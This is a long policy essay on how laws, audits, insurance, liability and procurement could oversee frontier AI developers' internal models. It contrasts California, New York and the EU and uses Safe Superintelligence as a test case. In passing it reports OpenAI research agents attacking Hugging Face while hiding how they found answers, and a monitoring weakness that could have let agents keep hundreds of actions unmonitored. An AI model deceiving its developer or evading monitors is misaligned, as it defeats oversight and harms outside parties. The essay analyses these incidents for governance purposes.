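Charnock and colleagues presented their proposal for regular reports on internal models at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The reports would include models that the company also sells if it uses them for sensitive work such as AI research, safety testing or running its core systems. A publicly sold model can do much more damage inside a company if it has permission to change how the company trains its next model.

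Their reports would cover four kinds of information, each of which could cause problems if a company published it in full.

| Category | Example of a question | Use to outsiders | Risk of publishing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What can the internal model do that the public ones cannot? | Shows a jump in dangerous skills, such as hacking | Competitors learn the company's plans and may speed up |
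| Usage | How long does the model work without human direction? | Shows how far an accident could spread | Competitors learn the company's methods, and the company may face criticism |
| Safety mitigations | What monitors the model, and has the company tried to fool the monitors? | Shows whether the protection suits the danger | Attackers, or the model itself, learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Who may use the model, and what happens if it misbehaves? | Shows whether anyone is responsible for stopping it | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to report |

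Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details only to regulators or trusted reviewers. A company could also briefly delay publishing anything a competitor might use. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. Because this schedule wouldn't depend on product launches, the reports would also cover models that never went on sale.

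If a company will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would first ask how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, what bad behaviour the company looks for and how it would respond, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

These answers would help only if they were specific. Before July, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. An outsider might have found this reassuring, but the monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack. A company should also have to list the activities it does not monitor, and include models still in training or testing. It could give the most sensitive parts of that list to a regulator privately.

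Large customers could ask for such a report as a condition of buying the company's public models. This would give them some influence over a model they never use, but only if the company needed their business. They would also have little financial reason to ask about risks that fall on others. Some laws already require certain developers to report to regulators on internal use.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because doing so would leave a written record that regulators could later use against them. That may discourage outright lies, but it does less to prevent wishful thinking under the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

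Reviewers with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood published the results of a similar review at OpenAI, which also found several. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

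## Which laws reach a developer without revenue or outside users

California and New York laws require some frontier developers to tell a regulator about the risks of their internal models. This duty applies only to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so it does not cover Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has never sold anything. Some lighter duties depend only on a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model, so they can apply to a laboratory with no customers.

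### California's two groups of developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, even if it never releases it.

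Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. SSI has reportedly raised about $8 billion, enough for many such runs, though the public does not know whether it has started one.

SB 53 gives every frontier developer four main duties:

- When it releases a model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions.
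- It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks from its models.
- It must not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a model. The framework has to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

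Affiliates are companies under common control, so xAI's total includes SpaceX's revenue. Nvidia's revenue would not count towards SSI's unless Nvidia controlled the company.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. An attack on one hospital might well fall below that threshold. A fall in share value does not count as damage, so the definition covers harm to people and property, which Anthropic's prospectus treated mainly as a possible cost to investors.

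SB 53 fines only large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but face no fine under it. SB 53 leaves other state laws in force, and those might supply a penalty, but they are an uncertain threat to a laboratory with billions of dollars. The fine is small even for the companies it covers. Anthropic's revenue in October 2026 was running at $81 billion a year, or $1 million about every six and a half minutes.

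The whistleblower rules have more force than the others against developers below the revenue threshold, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue any frontier developer and recover legal fees. However, these rules protect only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Other researchers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the incident rule is. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, and it requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack might count because OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, and its agents aimed to disguise how they had found their answers. But OpenAI could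 argue that a scoring program is not a safety control. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so customers and investors could not look up whether OpenAI had filed one.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions as SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives frontier developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must also send summaries of internal risk every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only large developers can be fined.

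New York also requires large developers to register, renew their registration every two years and help pay for the regulator. A private company has to name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. That information would be useful to have about a secretive laboratory like SSI, but a company without revenue does not have to register.

The act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Its definition of a developer includes only nongovernmental organisations, so the act may not cover a laboratory that is part of a foreign government.

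The original version of the New York law could have reached SSI. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original law combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. The $139 million training run in the example would have met both requirements even if the developer had no revenue.

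Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. California and New York both considered an audit requirement but dropped it. Such a requirement would help with a laboratory like SSI only if it applied regardless of revenue.

### When the EU's rules begin

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, even free of charge. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the California bill.

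Just Security reports that enforcement of these duties starts in August 2026. It also notes that neither the Act nor its compliance guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk, so the company has considerable freedom to decide what is safe enough.

The Act is less clear about models that stay inside a company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that it probably covers most of them. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. A company usually builds such a system when it gives a model tools and access to its computers. Kwon and Casper also think the Act's exemption for scientific research should not cover work on commercial models.

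But the same recital excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This weakens Kwon and Casper's argument. Anthropic would struggle to claim that a model writing much of the code for the next Claude was not essential to a product. SSI could make that claim more easily because it has no product. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but are not binding, so courts would have to settle the point.

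### Four developers under the same rules

The table assumes that each developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and does some of its work in both California and New York. It also assumes that the open-weight publisher has less than $500 million in revenue.

| Developer or model | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller | All duties, with fines | All duties, with registration and fines | All duties for models with systemic risk, if it sells in the EU |
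| Large seller's unreleased model | Safety framework, confidential risk summaries and incident reports; no public report on the model | Much the same | Unclear; depends on whether the use is purely internal |
| Well-funded laboratory with no revenue or release | Incident reports, no misleading statements and whistleblower protection; no fines under the act | Incident reports and no misleading statements; no fines under the act | Probably none while its use is purely internal |
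| Publisher of free open-weight models | The laboratory's duties plus a short report at release; no fines under the act | The laboratory's duties plus a short report at release; no fines under the act | All duties for models with systemic risk, if it supplies the model in the EU |

The state laws are therefore strongest where customers already have some influence. Anthropic has business customers to lose and must also explain its safety practices to two states. SSI has no customers and would not have to publish a safety framework. The compute threshold still brings SSI under the incident rules, but a regulator would learn little about it until after a serious incident.

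The publisher of open-weight models is in a similar position in the United States, where millions of people might use its model for free without adding to the revenue counted towards the threshold. It is not in that position in the EU, where the rule on free supply deals with this case better.

A company can also trigger the release rules without selling to the general public. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview would probably count as deployment, but Nvidia's private look at SSI's research probably would not, because Nvidia was evaluating it.

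### Why the states chose revenue

Legislators wrote in SB 53's opening findings that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the revenue threshold as a way to put stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping basic duties for the rest.

The threshold was also a concession to the bill's opponents. Late amendments raised it from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and made companies' assessments of internal use confidential. Several technology trade groups had opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

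Small companies need some protection. If writing a safety framework and the reports cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $20 million in the bank would spend a quarter of its money on them in the first year. The same work would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1 per cent of a year's sales, and it would cost SSI less than 0.1 per cent of the money it has raised. If the aim is to spare companies that cannot afford the work, revenue is the wrong measure for SSI. Even if interest counted as revenue, $8 billion earning 4 per cent would bring in only $320 million a year.

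The compute threshold already excludes most small firms, because few can spend $139 million on one training run. It will exclude fewer of them as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every year, the same run would cost less than $9 million after four years, and companies with modest budgets might cross the threshold. A second test of size therefore makes sense, but it could measure spending or capital instead of sales.

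Revenue works better as a rough measure of how many people a company's products might harm. A company with higher revenue usually has more users, so a fault can affect more people and more criminals could misuse the model. This reasoning does not apply to free models or to agents that escape from an internal test.

The revenue threshold can also exclude a fast-growing developer. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, so it would not have counted as a large developer in 2025 if SB 53 had been in force then, even though the American military began using Claude that March. It would have counted under the original $100 million threshold.

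By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. One aim is to make sure that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced" developers, a description that fits SSI much better than the revenue threshold does. The department must also consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A threshold based on last year's revenue does well on the first point, and outsiders can check it when a company publishes audited accounts. But the department can only advise, because the late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition.

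### What a regulator can miss inside a company

Even laws that cover an internal model may not reveal much about it. Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the EU and state laws and in a bill before Congress.

It is unclear which internal uses count. Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. It could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A model that helps build its successor is doing useful work and is also part of a research project, so a company could describe its use either way.

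Another gap opens when a model changes between assessments. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day in February and gives it new tools. By March its abilities could be very different, although each change looked too small to report. The company might also have made several versions of it for different teams. Developers can change an internal model more freely than one sold to customers, whose software depends on the model staying fairly stable.

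The state laws let companies define which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, instead requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, for example because it gained new tools. This suits a constantly changing model better. However, the company still decides whether a change is material, and it could treat 20 small changes as harmless without considering their combined effect.

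Regulators still lack information about internal models. Users, researchers and journalists may notice a fault in a released model, but an internal model may leave no public trace. Regulators may have the power to demand documents, but they first need to know what to ask for and which company to ask. New York's register will list large developers but not the models they use internally. The quarterly reports contain summaries but not the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Under the EU's code, companies must prepare detailed reports only for models they place on the market.

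Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. A regulator can therefore examine confidential work without publishing it. But nuclear inspectors have established standards to apply, while AI inspectors would have to rely much more on their own judgement.

Several changes could narrow these gaps. A law could apply whenever an internal model does important work, has access to sensitive systems or runs with reduced safeguards. These tests would track the danger closely, but they would depend on companies reporting their own use honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to measure, though it would cover some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. Regulators could also require companies to record every important change to a model and let inspectors read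 the records. That would directly address the January-to-March problem but create more work for companies and regulators.

Kwon and Casper also suggest that regulators could restrict a company's external sales until its internal models comply. This could be a powerful threat against Anthropic or OpenAI, but like a customer boycott, it would have no effect on a company with no sales.

### Regulating companies by what they spend

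Another option is entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of a feature of the company rather than of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest research spending as the trigger. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

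This test can cover a laboratory that has no customers or revenue. SSI would be covered if it spent $8 billion evenly over five years ($1.6 billion a year), but not if it spent the same amount over ten ($800 million a year). Most other new laboratories would not be covered either, since the 28 besides SSI that *The Economist* counted had raised a little over $500 million each on average. Because the test includes money a developer "plans to spend", the law can also apply before the money is spent, whereas the revenue threshold depends on the previous year's revenue.

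Ball and Ramakrishnan object to relying on training compute because it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was much smaller than many leading models but beat them at mathematics and programming. It had learned to work through a problem before answering. Such models improve when they get more computing power at the time of use, which a threshold based only on training does not count.

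Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Stix and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a company could build an equally capable model without reaching California's threshold.

It can also be hard to decide which computing counts as training. Developers restart failed runs and use one model to write training data for another. They may also soon have models that keep learning while in use, and SSI is rumoured to have one already. If every operation such a model performed counted as training, it would eventually cross any fixed threshold, even if it had become no more dangerous.

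A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, much like the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

Spending is also a suitable basis for deciding which developers a law covers when the risks come from the company as a whole. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or combine several small models into a more dangerous system. Testing only one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might not have revealed what 700 could do together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become riskier overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business. They contrast this with a drug, which normally does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

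Under this approach, a company might report regularly on dangerous new abilities in any model it is training, storing or using, and report major decisions in between. Nobody would have to decide when an old model had become a new one. This would suit SSI, which might go for years without a release that would trigger a report.

Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. This answer is fairly convincing for formal subsidiaries but less so for favours between separate companies. If a chip maker that had invested in a laboratory sold it $1.5 billion of computing for $700 million, the laboratory could stay below the threshold while doing the same research.

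A harder objection is that a company might build something dangerous for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, and they admit they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They think the biggest spenders would still need special rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first.

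They also describe a combined rule that would cover any developer that had either trained a model above a compute threshold or spent more than a set amount. Each test could catch some companies that the other missed. In California, adding a spending test as an alternative to the $500 million revenue test would bring a frontier developer like SSI under the stricter duties without removing any developer already covered.

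### Federal promises and stalled bills

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit describes the accord as legally unenforceable. SSI did not sign it, and Nvidia's signature does not bind the laboratories it invests in.

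Just Security reported in April 2026 that bills to set binding federal rules, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, had repeatedly stalled in committee. Members of Congress disagreed along party lines, argued over whether to override state laws and worried about falling behind China.

One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would apply to a laboratory without revenue. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to Kwon and Casper, it would require every developer of advanced AI to take part in a government testing programme and hand over its code, training data and model on request. The main penalty for refusing would be a ban on releasing the model. SSI could keep its model inside the company for years without being affected by that ban, and the government might not know there was anything to request.

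Just Security proposes that regulators should be able to pause a model's release if its risks are unacceptable. This power would have the same weakness, because regulators would step in only when a developer wanted to release the model widely. Just Security also suggests requiring licences for training runs above a set amount of computing power, which could apply to SSI much earlier. The government could enforce these licences through the few companies that supply advanced chips and cloud computing.

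Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on January 3, 2027. Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce theirs and win over a new set of members.

Congress could also weaken the existing rules. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a policy framework that sought to override state regulation of frontier AI and, according to Just Security, to discourage Congress from regulating it instead. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the Pentagon could in principle write contract terms that displaced part of the law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, Anthropic and OpenAI would no longer have to report to California on their internal models. SSI would lose only the few duties that apply to it now.

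## Audit mandates, insurance, liability and procurement as ways to close the gap

California and New York make large developers describe how they manage risk, but neither state requires an independent check of the description. A law could require one. It could also make developers carry insurance, make them pay for the harm they cause, or stop government agencies from buying models that no outsider has examined. These measures differ a good deal in how much they depend on a developer having customers or revenue.

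### What an auditor could find out

If the law requires audits, developers must undergo them even if they have no customers or their customers never ask for one. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they must take on trust. The costs in the table are their loose estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

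| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some private documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, other models, any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, computing records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
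| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All this plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

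At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for how it works. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to confirm that the company ran them as described, and checks that the model being examined is the one customers get. Outside reviews of internal models in 2026, such as METR's, suggest that companies can give outsiders roughly this much access, at least when they want to.

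At level 3 the auditor also accounts for the company's computing power, which makes it hard to hide a large model. If a company has 100,000 chips but can account for the use of only 80,000 last month, the other 20,000 could have completed about a fifth of the 10²⁶-operation training run in the earlier example.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why the audit level matters. A level 1 audit of ChatGPT would not have covered the research models that carried out most of the attack. A level 2 auditor might have looked at the hacking tests or sampled something else. A level 3 auditor could have examined any activity, and so would have had a much better chance of noticing that OpenAI's monitors did not cover those tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level would reliably have caught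 this problem, so a mandate meant to cover internal models should name them.

An auditor also needs a standard to measure the company against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require a company to have a policy. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own policy, the company can pass by promising less. An audit cannot by itself make a company change its behavior. Customers who read a bad report can leave, but if a laboratory has no customers, a regulator would need the power to act on the findings.

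### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor can also replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could turn into rubber-stamping, as they say financial audits did before the 2008 crisis. AI assessors have another reason to be lenient, because they need the developer's permission to test its next model.

Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove this pressure, since an auditor that writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. That limit would be hard to apply in such a small industry. If an audit firm's only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide almost 17 per cent of its fees.

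Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and they want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and those companies. They also suggest that someone other than the audited company could pay for the audit, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or the whole industry through a levy. They recommend no particular arrangement because there is little evidence on which works best.

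In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Pollution is also much easier to measure a second time than the safety of an AI model.

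### California prepares for audits without requiring them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these auditors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess if the payment does not depend on the result. They must also be free of the company's control, but these conditions rule out only the most obvious conflicts of interest.

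The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters reports that the bill bars auditors from auditing a company if a financial or personal tie would impair their independence, and from seeking a job there during the audit. It also protects whistleblowers at audit firms. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

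Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes the registry as preparation in case a later law requires audits. SB 813 explicitly allows companies to develop and use AI in California without an audit.

SB 813 could still put some pressure on developers through the courts. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under one of the standards identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer might therefore commission an audit to help its defence. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that this could turn a voluntary audit into an expected one. The effect will probably be weakest on secretive laboratories, which have less reason to expect a lawsuit.

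Other governments are trying similar schemes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut created a pilot programme in the spring of 2026 with up to five approved verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. Under these schemes, developers would typically still choose and pay the verifiers.

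### How insurance could reward safety

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how likely its customer is to make a claim and how much the claim would cost. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of insured harm. The expected claim is $1 million a year, and the premium might be $1.3 million after the insurer adds its costs and profit. If better safeguards halved the risk, the premium would fall to $650,000, so the developer would save money if those safeguards cost less than $650,000 a year.

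This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguards are better. If the insurer charges $1.3 million either way, the developer saves nothing by installing them and may care less about accidents than it did before it had insurance.

Insurers wrote many of their policies without today's AI in mind. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers are moving to exclude harm from AI, while others sell special policies that cover it. Exclusions often need government approval, and powerful insurers may prefer to delay the decision. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule quickly on requests for exclusions.

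A clear insurance exclusion could strengthen pressure from customers. If a bank's insurer will not pay for a model's wrong answers, the bank has more reason to look for an audited model. If the policy's wording is unclear, the bank may assume it is covered and the insurer may assume the bank is not, so neither examines the model.

A developer without customers has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. An article in AI Frontiers proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that those who judge a developer's safety lose money if they are wrong. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay the victims, whereas an auditor may lose some reputation.

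Compulsory insurance could also help when a company is too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. In the earlier example, a company with assets of 50 refused to spend 2 to remove a 1 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If it had to insure against the full 1,000, its premium would be at least 10. It would then save money by spending 2 to remove the risk, provided the insurer noticed the improvement and dropped the premium.

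Insurance can also put pressure on unprofitable developers, because premiums are due now, while a damaged reputation reduces profits they may not earn for years. If the law required cover before a very large training run, even a laboratory with no revenue would have to pay for it with its investors' money.

### Why insurers might not reduce the risk

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do this job. They point to cyber insurance, which they say did little to reduce policyholders' overall risk.

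Cyber insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report any attack except a breach of personal data. Most early policies covered only such breaches. The data insurers did collect soon went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Insurers also struggled to judge whether a company had good security. They mostly relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up protections such as encryption. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so they gave companies little reason to invest in security.

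Even after an attack, insurers did not always learn which protections had been in place. The lawyers they hired to oversee investigations sometimes kept this information out of the records, in case someone used it in a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers in such a market help their customers avoid liability more than they help them avoid accidents.

They expect AI to be harder still in many cases. A hospital may never learn that a criminal used an AI model to write the software that attacked it, so the attack would never enter an insurer's data on AI. Self-driving cars are an exception, because crashes are visible and could become frequent enough to study. Failures of a laboratory's internal research models are much less likely to be visible or frequent enough to study. If insurers again based premiums on revenue, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would pay almost nothing.

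This is a serious problem for AI Frontiers' proposal. Cyber insurers also had their own capital at stake, yet they could not reliably reward good security. Compulsory insurance would probably need auditors with deep access to the developer, and the law would have to require that access so insurers could not compete by asking for less. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer reporting rules like those in California's SB 53, which would gradually produce the missing data. But California keeps individual incident reports confidential, so the state would have to find a way to share their contents.

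Very large losses are a separate problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 banks, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $10 million because of a faulty model. If the banks use unrelated models, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If they all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in any year it has a 1 per cent chance of owing $10 billion. The average cost is the same, but the second case could bankrupt the insurer.

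American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor operators must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than it covers, contribute to a shared pool. The law also caps their total liability, so others bear any losses above the cap. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect insurance to work best for ordinary accidents from AI use, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing a frontier model.

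### What liability adds

If a developer had to pay damages, it would have a reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. The provider in the earlier example would not spend 6 on safety work that earned it only 5, even if the work prevented harm of 100 to outsiders. It would do the work if it expected to pay damages for just 2 of that 100. So when customers already pay for most of the cost, liability can help even if most victims never sue. If the work cost 30, the provider would do it only if it expected to pay more than 25 in damages otherwise.

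Victims generally do not need a contract with a developer to sue it, so even a company with no customers can be liable. Hugging Face, for example, could in principle sue OpenAI over an attack by models that OpenAI never planned to release. Hugging Face at least knows whose agents attacked it, whereas a hospital attacked by a criminal using an AI model would first have to find out which model it was. The hospital would then usually have to show that the developer had been careless, and that this carelessness led to the harm even though the criminal chose to attack.

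A developer also cannot pay more in damages than it has. SSI's roughly $8 billion would cover the damage to a hospital many times over, but the company raised that money to spend it. If it had spent $7 billion by the time its model was ready, only about $1 billion would be left for victims. For a developer that depends on investors' money, the threat of damages may be weakest when its models are most powerful.

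### Trading certificates for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an incentive for developers to accept outside checks voluntarily. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be shielded from tort lawsuits (claims for damages over injuries or losses) when customers misuse their models. The certifying bodies would compete on matters such as cost and technical standards, and Ball hopes this competition would reveal which methods work best.

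Suppose certification, including the extra safety work, costs $20 million. A developer that expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $50 million a year would join, but one that expects them to cost only $5 million would not. A developer with no outside users has no customers who could misuse its models, so Ball's protection would be worth nothing to it. The offer is most attractive to companies that already sell a great deal and have good reason to worry about lawsuits.

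It can also leave victims without compensation. If a criminal customer used a certified developer's model to attack the hospital, the hospital could lose its claim against the only defendant able to pay. That might be reasonable if the certificate showed that the developer had done everything practical to prevent misuse. Brundage and colleagues consider protection most defensible in that case, and warn against giving companies "something for nothing" in return for shallow audits. According to AI Frontiers' article, competing certifiers paid by developers also have a financial reason to be lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, which are needed because certifiers compete.

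If Schwarcz and Wolff are right that liability does little about the gravest AI risks, society loses less by giving some of it up, but the promise of protection from liability is also a weaker reward for being careful.

An early version of SB 813 contained a trade like Ball's. The final law lets a court consider an audit but does not protect anyone from being sued. Certification under Connecticut's pilot similarly helps a company in court but does not fully shield it.

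### What governments can demand as buyers

A government can set conditions on its own purchases without regulating the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the government could specify the level of an audit, the risks it must cover and the auditor's qualifications. They also want government contracts to require developers to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

These conditions could affect more than direct sales. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, defence contractors had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. A rule that contractors may use only audited models would likewise affect developers that sell nothing directly to the government.

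The influence of procurement depends on how much a developer needs the sales. The Pentagon's $200 million contract was a small part of Anthropic's revenue, but it would be half the revenue of a developer that earned $400 million a year. Procurement may therefore work best on developers that are still growing and short of revenue.

Public buyers also have their own interests. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions, so a government that cares about safety would need to set the conditions centrally rather than leave them to whichever agency wants the model. Audits would also have to cover more than the product on sale, because developers sometimes make a special version for a government customer, and auditing that version could reveal very little about the models they use internally.

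Procurement has no effect on a developer that sells nothing to governments or their contractors. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and say it is uncertain whether demand from insurers, investors and business customers would compensate.

### How strict should a standard be?

Binding rules could also do damage, and Tsoy offers a way to think about how much. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies that use a chatbot, a minimum standard either raises safety investment or changes nothing, but a very strict one can make the model unprofitable. A simplified version, which leaves out the provider's own safety work, gives the gain from using the model at one agency as:

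gain = 120 − k − 2,500/k

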